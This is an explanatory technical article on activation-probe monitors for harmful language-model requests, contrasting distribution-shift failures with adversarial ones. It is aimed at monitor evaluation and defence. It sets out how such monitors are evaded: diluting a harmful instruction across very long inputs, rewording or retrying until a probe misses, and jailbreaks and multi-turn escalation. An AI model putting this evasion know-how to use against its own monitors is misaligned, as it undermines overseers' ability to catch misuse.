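# Telling distribution-shift failures from adversarial failures in activation-based monitors

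## How an activation-based monitor works and where it can fail

An activation-based monitor is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal computations and flags requests or behaviour that look harmful. A company that runs a chatbot might use one to catch people who want help with a cyberattack. A monitor can miss harmful text because its developers never trained it on text of that kind, such as much longer documents, another language or another subject. It can also miss harmful text because someone has searched for wording that gets past it. More varied training data may well repair a monitor that fails on long documents, but it may do much less about someone who can keep rewording a request until it gets past the monitor. Both failures happen inside the same short calculation, which this section describes first.

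### From text to verdict

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Every layer computes a list of numbers for each token, called the token's activation at that layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, the list has 4,096 numbers. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi, 2026) uses activations from the final layer, while *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) uses a middle layer of Google's model. Nobody assigned meanings to the individual numbers, but the model uses them to predict what text comes next. They therefore carry a lot of information about the text so far, some of which may bear on whether a request is dangerous.

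A probe turns activations into a score. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

score = w·x + b

Here x is the activation, w the list of weights and b the constant. If activations had only two numbers, with x = (2, −1), w = (1.5, 0.5) and b = −1, the score would be 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5. A higher score means more evidence of harm.

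Developers run texts labelled harmful or benign through the model, store the activations, and fit weights that push the harmful scores up and the benign ones down, usually by logistic regression. An even simpler method uses the difference between the average harmful activation and the average benign activation as w. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) compares the two methods. Both use only activations and labels, so the probe can rely on any feature that separates the harmful examples from the benign ones, even if that feature has nothing to do with harm.

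A request has many tokens, so it has many activations, and the monitor needs one score for the whole. The rule that gets it there is the readout. With n tokens, and xⱼ for the activation of token j, the common readouts are:

- Last token: score = w·xₙ + b
- Mean: score = (1/n) Σⱼ (w·xⱼ + b)
- Attention-weighted mean: score = Σⱼ aⱼ (w·xⱼ) + b, where aⱼ = exp(q·xⱼ) / Σₖ exp(q·xₖ)
- Maximum: score = maxⱼ (w·xⱼ + b)

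In the attention readout, q is another list of weights that the developers fit along with w. It determines how much each token counts, given by aⱼ. The aⱼ are positive and add up to 1. Details vary between versions; Kramár and colleagues, for instance, use several such weightings at once and put a small neural network in front of them.

The choice of readout, meaning how token scores are combined into one score, can determine whether a monitor flags an input. Suppose a harmful instruction of 20 tokens, each scoring +4, sits in a file of 2,000 tokens whose other 1,980 tokens score −1. The mean is −0.95, barely different from that of a harmless file, while the maximum is +4. But the maximum is more prone to false alarms, because any one of the 2,000 tokens in a harmless file could score high by chance.

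Finally, the monitor flags the input if its score exceeds a threshold and otherwise lets it through. Developers use data to choose the threshold, but they do so in different ways. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) sets it so that about 95% of a sample of harmful requests score above it. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic set thresholds so that each classifier they compare refuses 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations. Kramár and colleagues minimise a weighted sum of errors in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. Each threshold suits the sample used to set it but may not suit other data.

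### Counting the errors

At a given threshold, a monitor's false positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign inputs it flags, and its false negative rate (FNR) is the share of harmful inputs it misses. The true positive rate (TPR), the share of harmful inputs it catches, is 1 − FNR. Raising the threshold lowers the FPR and raises the FNR.

Many papers instead report AUROC, the chance that a random harmful input scores higher than a random benign one. Writing S⁺ for the score of a random harmful input and S⁻ for that of a random benign one, Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives it as

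AUROC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻)

An AUROC of 0.5 means the probe ranks harmful inputs above benign ones no more often than chance, and 1 means it always does. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it is useful for comparing probes whose scores lie on different scales, which is why Bajwa and Poesio prefer it. But an operator has to run the monitor at a particular threshold, so another common measure is the true positive rate (TPR) at a 1% false positive rate (FPR). This is the share of harmful inputs the monitor catches when its threshold is set to flag 1% of benign inputs.

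An example shows how much these measures can differ. A service receives 1,000,000 benign requests and 100 harmful ones, and its monitor has an AUROC of 0.95. If the scores of both groups follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation, the two means are about 2.33 standard deviations apart, and we can calculate the counts for any threshold from that distance.

| FPR | Benign requests flagged | Harmful requests caught | Harmful requests missed |
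|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100,000 | 85 | 15 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 22 | 78 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 8 | 92 |

None of these rows is attractive. At 1% FPR, reviewers would go through 200 false alarms for every real case and never see half the real cases. Reducing the false alarms to a hundred would mean missing 92 of the 100 harmful requests. Benign requests are so numerous that only the extreme top of their score range matters, but AUROC averages over the whole range.

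Real scores don't follow exact normal distributions, but measured monitors can give similar results. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect conversations in which a model's answer could have serious real-world consequences. Their attention probe averaged an AUROC above 0.95 on the development data. On the test data, their best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes cases at 1% FPR, compared with 55% for the best language model they tried as a monitor.

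Gao reports a starker failure. A monitor that predicted whether an AI agent would carry out malicious instructions planted in a tool's output had an AUROC of 0.922, but it caught none of 38 cases at a threshold fixed beforehand for a 5% false-alarm budget. This is partly because the AUROC scored attempts singly, while each case consisted of up to ten attempts at the same task, and one alarm on a safe attempt used up the budget for the whole case. If each of ten independent attempts has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, so the threshold has to be much stricter than the AUROC would suggest. The result shows that a monitor with a good AUROC can still catch nothing at its chosen threshold, but 38 cases is a small sample (Gao had set 40 as the minimum), and the result doesn't estimate how monitors perform in general.

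AUROC and the detection rate at a fixed false positive budget can move in opposite directions. In an exploratory run on other data, Gao retrained a monitor to do well at low false positive rates only. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, while its detection rate at the 10% budget rose from 0.778 to 0.811. A similar attempt at the 5% budget made detection worse, so this kind of retraining doesn't reliably help.

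### Why developers use probes anyway

The main reason to use a probe is that it costs less to run than the obvious alternative, a second language model that reads every conversation. Kramár and colleagues note that this could double the bill if the second model is about as capable as the one it monitors. A probe reuses activations that the model has already computed, so it adds little computation. Cunningham and colleagues report that a probe that reads every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Even a small separate model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. Khatri and colleagues found that their probe ran in under a millisecond, while generating a response typically took 50 to 500 milliseconds.

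A monitor that uses so little compute doesn't need to be good enough to act alone. It can screen everything and pass suspicious cases to a model that uses more compute, so that a false alarm leads to some extra computation rather than a wrongly refused customer. Cunningham and colleagues ran such a system in shadow mode on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05%. Going beyond a trial, Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind report the "successful deployment of misuse mitigation probes in user-facing instances of Gemini".

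However, a second stage only helps with false alarms, because a harmful request that gets a low score from the probe never reaches the second-stage model.

### Four places where a monitor can go wrong

The hardest benign inputs for a monitor are hard negatives, which resemble harmful inputs in topic or wording. For example, a student who asks how the 2017 Equifax breach worked uses much the same vocabulary as someone planning a similar attack. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further study flagged 0.7% of ordinary short requests and 6.71% of hard negatives at the same threshold.

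Schwarz built a test entirely from hard negatives, which makes it a useful case for diagnosis. He fitted probes on five models, using 100 plainly harmful requests and 100 ordinary ones per model. AUROC was 0.996 to 0.999 on new requests of the same broad kind, but fell to between 0.701 and 0.860 on 70 pairs in which a harmful and a harmless request shared a topic and a similar form. On a community-modified version of Llama 3.1 8B, the original threshold flagged all 70 harmful requests and 69 of the 70 harmless ones. The fault could lie in any of four places, and possibly in more than one.

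**The threshold is misplaced.** New material can shift all scores up or down together, which preserves their order but leaves the old threshold in the wrong place. Gao found that thresholds set for a 10% false positive rate produced rates of 18.7% to 20.0% on test data. One can test for this by keeping the probe fixed, choosing a new threshold on some labelled examples of the new material, and counting errors on the rest. If errors return to their old level, the threshold was the problem. For Schwarz's Llama probe, a new threshold reduced the average of the false positive and false negative rates from 0.49 to 0.33. Across the five models, that average was still 0.229 to 0.329 with new thresholds, so the old thresholds explained only part of the error.

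**The readout misses information that the activations contain.** The harmful instruction buried in a long file is an example. Changing only the readout, with the same model, layer and training data, tests for this failure. When Kramár and colleagues switched from averaging over the entire input to taking the attention-weighted mean within short windows and keeping the highest result, the share of missed attacks in very long inputs fell from 87.88% to 3.03%. McKenzie and colleagues compared six readouts on the same data and found that the last-token readout consistently performed poorly, probably because the stakes of a conversation often depend on the whole conversation.

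**The model does not represent the property in this kind of input.** A model that can barely read a language may compute nothing that separates harmful requests in it from harmless ones, in which case no probe can help. The same is true of facts that aren't in the text. Schwarz points out, for example, that a probe cannot observe whether a security tester really has permission to attack a server. Refitting the probe on labelled examples of the new kind and testing it on unseen ones can show whether the activations contain the needed information. Schwarz did this for three of his models and got AUROCs of 0.980 to 0.995, so their activations did contain information that distinguished the pairs. McKenzie and colleagues saw a gain from refitting on as few as 32 examples of the new material.

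A failed refit is harder to interpret, because another layer or a more flexible probe might still succeed. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, first ask the model itself the question and keep only the items it answers correctly. If the probe then misses one, it is unlikely to be because the model didn't know the answer.

**The probe learned a shortcut that happened to match the labels.** If every harmful training example concerns weapons and every benign one concerns cooking, a probe that detects weapons will appear to detect harm perfectly. Bajwa and Poesio stress that a high score on held-out examples from the same source cannot expose the shortcut, because those examples contain it too. To check for a shortcut, developers can remove it from the data, or add examples in which it predicts the wrong label, and then train and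 test again. McKenzie and colleagues removed training examples that a simple word-counting classifier could sort using words such as "minor" or "trivial". Bajwa and Poesio excluded the system prompt (the standing instructions given to the model) from their deception probe's input, because the prompt contained the word "deceptive".

Schwarz's broad training data seem to have had this weakness. Classifiers given only the words of each request scored 0.976 to 0.987 on the broad task but 0.535 to 0.567 on the pairs, which is close to chance. Since vocabulary alone was enough to do well on the broad task, the activation probes may have relied on something similar. When Schwarz refitted the word-only classifiers on the pairs, the best of them reached 0.955, so at least part of what the refitted activation probes learned could also be a new set of verbal cues rather than harm itself.

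## What separates a distribution-shift failure from an adversarial one

Distribution-shift and adversarial failures differ in how the input was selected, which the text alone often doesn't reveal. A misplaced threshold, an unsuitable readout, a gap in what the model represents or a learned shortcut can cause either kind of failure. For example, a probe that relies on vocabulary will miss a harmful request from someone who happens to use unusual words, and it will also miss one from someone who tried thirty wordings and kept the one that worked.

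### Two ways to select an input

A distribution-shift failure is an error on an input whose source differs from the training data and doesn't depend on the monitor's verdicts. The source might be all the Portuguese requests that a service receives in a month. If Q stands for the source, the average error on it is

Shift risk = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from Q

Here x is a text, y its correct label (harmful or benign) and f(x) the monitor's classification. The loss ℓ is 1 if the classification is wrong and 0 if it is right, and E is the average over examples drawn from Q. When Q contains only harmful requests, the shift risk is the false negative rate on Q.

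An adversarial failure is an error on an input that someone selected because it defeats the monitor, or a stand-in for it, such as a similar probe that the attacker trained. Tu, Zhang and Tao (2018), in *Theoretical Analysis of Adversarial Learning*, define the corresponding risk as

Adversarial risk = E[max ℓ(f(x′), y)], with (x, y) drawn from P and the maximum taken over all x′ in N(x)

P is the source of the original requests, and N(x) is the set of inputs the attacker may send in place of x. In image research, N(x) usually contains every picture that differs from x only by tiny pixel changes. For a monitor, a sensible N(x) contains the rewordings that still ask for the same harmful help and get it from the model. If a rewording has lost the harmful content, a low score is correct and the attacker gains nothing. To guard against such rewordings in their red-teaming data, Kramár and colleagues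 had a language model check that the answers were harmful.

The maximum assumes an attacker who always finds the worst input. Real attackers stop somewhere, so what an experiment measures is

Adversarial risk under a given search = E[ℓ(f(A(x, g, B)), y)], with (x, y) drawn from P

A is the search method, which returns some text from N(x). The classifier g, which is either the monitor f or a stand-in for it, provides the classifications that guide the search. B is the search budget. This risk can't exceed the maximum, and it can be far lower if the search is weak. Pydi and Jog (2022) point out in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* that the literature contains numerous definitions with subtle differences. A figure for adversarial risk therefore means little unless the allowed set and the search are reported with it.

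A monitor's miss rate on randomly chosen rewordings can be far lower than an attacker's chance of getting past it, even when the monitor and the possible rewordings are the same. Suppose a harmful request has 1,000 allowed rewordings and the monitor misses three of them. If people choose a rewording at random, the miss rate is 0.3%. An attacker who tries 100 different rewordings at random has about a 27% chance of finding one that the monitor misses, and an attacker with time to try all 1,000 is certain to find one.

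Neither formula has a term for how the text looks, so a request written in the style of a pirate can be an ordinary shift even if it looks like a trick. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) tests probes on eight fixed style changes under the heading "Adversarial Robustness". On the smallest model, with about a billion parameters, the average score was 0.652 and the score for the pirate style was 0.499, where 0.5 is chance. These are distribution-shift failures because the list of styles was fixed, with no search for one that defeats the probe. The paper's explanation, that probes trained on narrow distributions are fragile, also describes a shift.

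An input that looks completely natural can also be adversarial. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) describes a dataset called ImageNet-A. Its makers downloaded labelled photographs from sites such as Flickr, ran the image classifier ResNet-50 on them, and kept only the ones it got wrong. They didn't alter the photographs, but the dataset is adversarial for ResNet-50 because the classifier's errors determined which photographs they kept. Developers who build a test set from their monitor's past misses also create a set of adversarial inputs, even though no attacker is involved.

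An input is adversarial in relation to a particular classifier. ImageNet-A's photographs were selected because they fooled one classifier, and for another they are just a fixed collection. Taori and colleagues found that classifiers less accurate than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on ImageNet-A, while among the more accurate ones each extra percentage point on the standard test brought at least eight on ImageNet-A. Scores also rose quickly on Swag, a language test whose makers had filtered out questions that existing models could answer. The best model scored 59% when Swag appeared, and two months later BERT scored 86%, about level with a human expert. A miss rate on attacks collected against last year's monitor may therefore be a poor measure of how hard this year's is to defeat.

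### Attacks on the model that never met the monitor

Monitors are often tested on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to answer requests it would normally refuse. These tests don't fit neatly into either definition. Someone may have searched extensively for a jailbreak, but only for one that gets past the model's refusals. If a monitor later misses it in a test, the input is adversarial for the model, but nobody selected it for its effect on the monitor.

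By the definitions above, this is a distribution-shift failure of the monitor. Results from Kramár and colleagues suggest that this classification is also useful. They applied existing jailbreaks to the harmful cyber requests in their test set. Their selected probe, which takes the highest attention-weighted mean over short windows, missed 8.58% of the plain requests and only 2.41% of the jailbroken ones. A linear probe that averages over the whole input missed 13.69% of the plain requests and 70.48% of the jailbroken ones. A search for inputs that evade a particular probe would be unlikely to lower that probe's miss rate, as these jailbreaks did for the selected probe. Their effect on both probes looks like a side effect of how they changed the text. The linear probe may have missed more jailbroken requests partly because averaging dilutes a harmful passage.

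Unlike a separate text classifier, a probe reads the activations of the model that the jailbreak targets. If the model's tendency to refuse and the probe's score depend on the same features of those activations, a search for prompts that the model won't refuse also unintentionally selects for low probe scores. Whether this happens has to be tested for each pair of model and probe, which is a good reason to report these jailbreaks separately from distribution-shift and adversarial failures.

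A monitor's failure on a jailbreak also changes from a distribution-shift failure to an adversarial one once the jailbreak's author starts using it against the complete system. If flagged requests get refused, every refusal reveals some information about the monitor's verdict. An attacker who keeps only the prompts that the whole system answered has therefore also selected for prompts that evade the monitor, even without knowing that it exists.

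### What retries do to a 3% miss rate

Suppose a monitor misses 3% of the harmful requests from some source, and one person makes 100 attempts. If every attempt has an independent 3% chance of getting past, the chance of at least one miss is

1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

Suppose instead that the monitor always misses the same 3% of requests, however they are worded, and always catches the rest. Retrying a caught request never helps, so the chance of getting through stays at 3% regardless of the number of attempts. Both monitors have the same average miss rate, so testing each request only once won't distinguish them.

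Most cases will lie between these extremes. Write θ for the chance that an attempt at a particular request gets past the monitor. A probe gives the same text the same score every time, so retries only help if the wording changes, and θ is best understood as the share of a request's rewordings that the monitor misses. If θ varies from request to request, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is

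1 − E[(1 − θ)ᴺ]

where E averages over requests. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, work this out for the case where θ follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. Its mean is α/(α + β). For large N, the share of requests that withstand all N attempts shrinks in proportion to N^(−α). The table applies their exact formula to four monitors that all miss 3% on average.

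| How the 3% is spread over requests | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly: θ is 3% for every request | 3% | 26% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| Unevenly: α = 0.3, β = 9.7 | 3% | 20% | 52% | 75% |
| Very unevenly: α = 0.03, β = 0.97 | 3% | 8% | 14% | 20% |
| 3% always missed, the rest never | 3% | 3% | 3% | 3% |

Feng and colleagues studied attacks that make language models comply, not attacks that get past probes, so the Beta rows illustrate the arithmetic and aren't estimates for any real monitor. Their experiments show that the spread matters in practice. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack method did worse than another on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. Using 100 attempts per request, they could predict the success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error below 2 percentage points, compared with about 12 for a simpler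 method. They warn that the parameters were fitted to one set of requests and one attack, and may not hold if either changes.

One easy step for developers is to try several wordings of each request and record the results for each request separately. With ten wordings per request, the four monitors in the table already look quite different, whereas with one wording per request the result is 3% for all four.

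The table still overstates the monitor's protection because it assumes that attackers learn nothing from failed attempts. An attacker who can tell which changes lowered the score will need fewer attempts than one who rewords at random. But the table also leaves out an advantage for the operator, since failed attempts leave a trace. At a uniform 3% miss rate, an attacker is flagged about 32 times on average before the first miss, and an operator who counts alarms per account may well step in before then.

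The average miss rate describes many people who each ask once. Out of 1,000 such requests from the same source, about 30 will get through. For one person who keeps trying, it determines only the first column of the table. It is also a lower bound on the average success rate of an attacker who is free to send the original request unchanged. A high miss rate on ordinary requests therefore implies that attackers will often succeed too, but a low one doesn't show that they will usually fail.

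### Are attacks just one more distribution shift?

Many researchers file attacks under distribution shift. Khaitan and Banerjee (2026), in *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, call adversarial examples "perhaps the most extreme form" of brittleness to shift, and Kramár and colleagues count them among the shifts to which language models remain vulnerable in production. The argument for this goes roughly as follows:

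1. The inputs that attackers send, taken together, have some distribution.
2. That distribution differs from the training data.
3. A distribution shift just is a difference between the training data and what a monitor meets in use, so attacks are a distribution shift.
4. Developers can therefore treat them like any other: collect examples, retrain, and test on fresh ones.

The first three steps are correct for a monitor that never changes, and there is a proof. Tu and colleagues replace every x with the worst x′ in its allowed set and call the resulting distribution P′. The adversarial risk under P then equals the ordinary risk under P′. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) and related work go further by considering every distribution that can be reached from the original by moving each example at most a distance r (an ∞-Wasserstein ball). *Distributionally Robust Optimization* contains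 a proof, under technical conditions, that the highest average loss over all these distributions equals the average loss when an attacker moves each example by up to r, so the attack is the worst distribution shift within that distance.

The argument fails at the retraining step because, as Tu and colleagues note, P′ "is not fixed and depends on the hypothesis", that is, on the classifier. Suppose a request has three wordings, A, B and C, and the monitor misses only A. Attackers send A. The developers retrain on these attacks, and the new monitor catches A but misses B. The miss rate on the collected attacks has fallen from 100% to zero, but the attackers switch to B, so the adversarial risk is still 100%. Portuguese speakers, by contrast, don't change how they write because developers have retrained a monitor on Portuguese. Their language may drift for other reasons, but improvements on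 a sample of it will mostly last.

One can state the difference as a matter of who moves last. With a distribution shift, the source Q is settled and the developers then look for a monitor f with a low risk on it. With an attack, the developers choose f first and the attacker then picks the worst distribution available, so they have to minimise a maximum:

- Distribution shift: choose f to minimise the risk on Q
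- Attack: choose f to minimise the highest risk on any Q′ in the attacker's reach

The theorem about the worst shift within a given distance supports this reading, because it equates an attack with a whole set of shifts rather than any single one. But the theorem is hard to apply to text, because its proof needs a numerical distance between inputs, and nobody has a reliable way to measure whether two differently worded inputs ask for the same thing.

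Evidence from image classification suggests that the two also behave differently. For several natural shifts, accuracy on the standard test predicts accuracy on the shifted test almost linearly across a wide range of classifiers. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) states that adversarial shifts don't follow this pattern, because classifiers with ordinary training have little or no resistance to attack however accurate they are, while some with special training have a fair amount. Some non-adversarial shifts also break the pattern, so the lack of a linear relationship doesn't prove that an attack has taken place.

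The argument does hold for attackers who never adapt. If people copy jailbreaks from a public list and give up when those fail, their inputs have a fixed distribution, and collecting examples and retraining should work about as well as they do for Portuguese.

### Is every malicious user an adversary of the monitor?

Someone might accept all this and still argue that harmful requests need no separate shift test, because the people who send them are attackers by definition. On this view, a malicious user wants the model's help with something harmful and the monitor is an obstacle to getting it, so the user has a reason to defeat the monitor, and anything they send is an attack on it.

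A user can have a reason to defeat a monitor without having searched for an input that defeats it. Someone who types a plain request for malware, gets an answer and leaves has not done any searching. Many such users presumably don't know there is a monitor. If the monitor missed the request because it was in Portuguese, the obvious remedy is more Portuguese training data.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, makes the same distinction. He trained probes on a benchmark of 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious, and tested them on held-out datasets. The malicious prompts include direct requests for help with crimes, jailbreaks, and instructions hidden in emails or documents. The people who wrote them meant harm or imitated people who do, but they didn't write with Fomin's probes in mind. He says he measures "static distribution shift", contrasts this with work on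 "worst-case attackers", and considers tests of the two complementary. The converse case is just as common. A tester whom a company pays to break its monitor means no harm, but every failure the tester finds is adversarial.

People who meet a refusal tend to try again, and a user who rewords a refused request is using the monitor's verdict. The same conversation can therefore contain a distribution-shift failure if the first message gets past the monitor, or an adversarial failure if the fifth does after four refusals. An operator who logs only the successful message loses the order of attempts, which is evidence of which kind of failure occurred. Typing errors are harder to classify because people make them both by accident and on purpose.

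How much effort to assume from an attacker depends on the service and its users. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) asks researchers who study an attack in a security context to give at least one realistic situation in which someone would have the motive and means to carry it out. For monitors, this rules out assuming that every harmful prompt comes from an expert with unlimited time, or that nobody will ever try twice.

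### Does robustness of one kind bring the other?

If robustness to distribution shift and robustness to attack improved together, developers could test for whichever is easier to measure. In image classification, *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) defines two kinds of robustness using the set E of all inputs that a classifier gets wrong. Robustness to random corruption is the probability that a corrupted image falls outside E. Robustness to attack is the probability that a clean image lies further than a distance ε from the nearest point of E. Since both depend on E, one might expect that shrinking E or moving it further from clean images would improve both.

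For a linear classifier and random noise, the link is exact. If noise with standard deviation σ in each coordinate causes errors at a rate μ, the distance from the clean input to the nearest error is

d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, d is about 0.23. The small colour images that Ford and colleagues used consist of 3,072 numbers, and noise of this size typically moves such an image by 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.5. A modest error rate under large random changes thus implies an error more than 20 times closer, for anyone who knows which way to go. Neural networks aren't linear, but the distances that Ford and colleagues measured for several of them came out near the prediction.

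A linear probe on a single activation is a linear classifier, so the formula applies to it exactly. A Llama-3.1-8B activation has 4,096 numbers, so the same noise moves it by 6.4, while the nearest error is still 0.23 away. But users can only change the text, and the formula doesn't establish whether any wording produces that particular small change in the activation.

Experiments in the same paper already showed the main difficulty, which is that a defence can improve average accuracy and still cause a large loss on one shift. Ford and colleagues tested classifiers on 15 kinds of corruption, each at five levels of severity. Adversarial training, in which developers train a classifier on attacks made against it during training, improved average accuracy over the whole benchmark, and so did training on random noise. But on the most severe change of contrast, adversarial training cut accuracy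 from 85.7% to 55.3%. The paper's most useful practical finding is that several published defences that had appeared to stop attacks, and later turned out not to, brought no improvement in random noise either, so a quick noise test could have revealed the problem.

A year later, Taori and colleagues tested the idea on a much larger scale, with 204 image classifiers under 213 conditions. More accurate classifiers do better on almost everything, so they measured what they call effective robustness:

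ρ = acc₂ − β(acc₁)

A classifier's effective robustness is its accuracy on a shifted test minus the accuracy expected from ordinary classifiers that score the same on the standard test. Among classifiers with special training or extra data, the correlation between robustness to attack and effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a newer set of photographs that reproduces the original test, was close to zero (−0.05). For robustness to artificial corruptions such as blur, the correlation was 0.24. Only training on larger and more varied data helped on several natural shifts, and the gains were small and inconsistent.

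Taori and colleagues also report exceptions. On video frames that look almost alike, classifiers with adversarial training had an effective robustness of 6.7 percentage points on one dataset and 4.9 on another. But their actual accuracy on those frames was mostly lower than that of the same classifiers without adversarial training, because they had lost so much accuracy in general. On a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions, one adversarially trained classifier gained in both effective robustness and actual accuracy.

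The definitions partly explain this mixture. If the adversarial risk over an allowed set is low, the risk is also low under any shift that draws inputs only from that set, because an average can't exceed a maximum. In the image work, the allowed set contained tiny changes to pixels. Neighbouring video frames come close to that set, but a new collection of photographs lies far outside it. Even inside the set, robustness to shift doesn't guarantee robustness to attack, because the average risk can be low while a few inputs that a search can find still cause failures.

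Later work hasn't settled on one answer. In a benchmark of 55 image classifiers, *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) reports an "inherent" trade-off between adversarial and natural robustness for any given architecture. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022) traces a trade-off to spurious features, such as a background that happens to go with a label. Adversarial training changes how far a classifier relies on these features, and so how it copes when the background changes. By contrast, *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) reports a gain from adversarial training and cites several earlier positive results. *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts* (2022) reports that robustness to attack carries over to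 kinds of images absent from the training data. That is encouraging, but it concerns whether a defence against attacks still works in a new domain, not whether the defence makes a classifier more accurate there.

In *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models*, Yang, Tab and colleagues (2024) measured how methods meant to improve one kind of robustness affected both, and found limited transfer. The correlation between the two was neutral for Llama 2 7B, negative for Llama 2 13B, and positive for Mixtral, a model from another developer. Since the sign changed between two sizes of the same model, there is little basis for predicting it for an untested monitor.

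The best direct evidence on probes comes from Kramár and colleagues. Switching from an ordinary attention probe to the windowed version removed nearly all the misses in very long inputs. But on red-teaming prompts in which a language model had rewritten each harmful request as part of a story, the miss rate fell only from 43.39% to 42.46%. The model made a single attempt per request, so this is a milder test than a real search for attacks. Kramár and colleagues also state that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

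Some of their other probes did far better on the stories, but they also flagged many harmless inputs. The one with the lowest miss rate, 3.94%, flagged 43.97% of harmless long inputs and 70.49% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. A probe that flags so much will catch most attacks without being any better at telling them from ordinary requests, so comparisons between probes need to control for general accuracy.

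## Long inputs and multi-turn conversations

Developers usually train monitors on short prompts, which differ from a chat where someone pastes in a whole code repository or arrives at a harmful request over ten messages. A user can do either without knowing that a monitor exists, so if the monitor misses the request, that is a distribution-shift failure. A better readout can remove most of the misses in long inputs but has so far done much less for conversations, although researchers often discuss the two cases together because both involve more text than a single question.

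### Dilution and accumulation

Suppose a harmful request consists of 50 tokens that each score +4, every other token in the input scores −1, and the threshold is 0. With n tokens in total, the mean readout gives

score = (50 × 4 − (n − 50)) / n = −1 + 250/n

The score is +0.25 in a 200-token input, so the monitor flags it. The score falls to zero at 250 tokens, and the monitor misses the same request in any longer input. At 100,000 tokens the score is −0.9975, while a harmless file of that length scores −1.

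Lowering the threshold wouldn't let the mean score separate harmful inputs from harmless ones. In an input of 900,000 tokens, the harmful request raises the mean by less than 0.0003. Real harmless files don't all average exactly −1, and if their averages differ by even 0.01, that variation hides the effect of the request.

Taking the maximum token score avoids dilution, but makes a false alarm more likely as the input grows. If each harmless token has a chance p of exceeding the threshold, and tokens are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n tokens is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at one in a million, that chance is 0.02% for 200 tokens and 59% for 900,000. To keep it at 1% for the longer input, p would have to be about one in 90 million. A few thousand short prompts contain perhaps a million tokens, far too few to check such a rate.

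Neighbouring tokens share a context, so their scores aren't independent and high scores tend to come in runs. Gao gives limits that hold for any dependence between tokens, with the chance of a false alarm lying between p and the smaller of np and 1. Here that range is one in a million to 90%, so developers have to measure the false positive rate on long harmless inputs and can't work it out from short ones.

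An attention-weighted mean resists dilution at first, but its weights add up to 1, so every added token takes some weight from the others. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that weights of this kind must spread out as the number of items grows. If q·x, which determines a token's weight, is 6 higher for the harmful tokens than for the rest, each harmful token counts e⁶, or about 403, times as much as a harmless one. The table continues this example.

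| Tokens in the input | Mean | Attention-weighted mean | Maximum | Chance of a false alarm under the maximum, if the input is harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | +0.25 | +3.96 | +4 | 0.02% |
| 100,000 | −0.998 | −0.16 | +4 | 9.5% |
| 900,000 | −0.9997 | −0.89 | +4 | 59% |

An attention readout can in principle cope with long inputs. With a gap of 12 instead of 6, the 50 harmful tokens would hold 90% of the weight even among 900,000 tokens. But training on short examples does little to push the gap that high, because in a 200-token input a gap of 6 already puts 99% of the weight on the harmful tokens.

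### A test with million-token prompts

In January 2026, Kramár and colleagues published a detailed test of these effects. Their probes use the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to flag requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes monitor only the user's input.

For the long harmless inputs, the researchers took ordinary coding questions from users and had Gemini recall several public code repositories related to each one. They kept the repositories with permissive licences and put them before or after the question. The resulting prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens, close to the model's limit of about a million. They made the long attacks in a similar way from short harmful requests, which they placed at the start, at the end, or just before the last repository. They did not use any probe's output to choose these positions.

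The multi-turn attacks are synthetic conversations that begin with harmless or ambiguous questions about security and escalate until the user asks for something openly malicious. The harmless conversations are hard negatives, which cover similar topics but never turn malicious.

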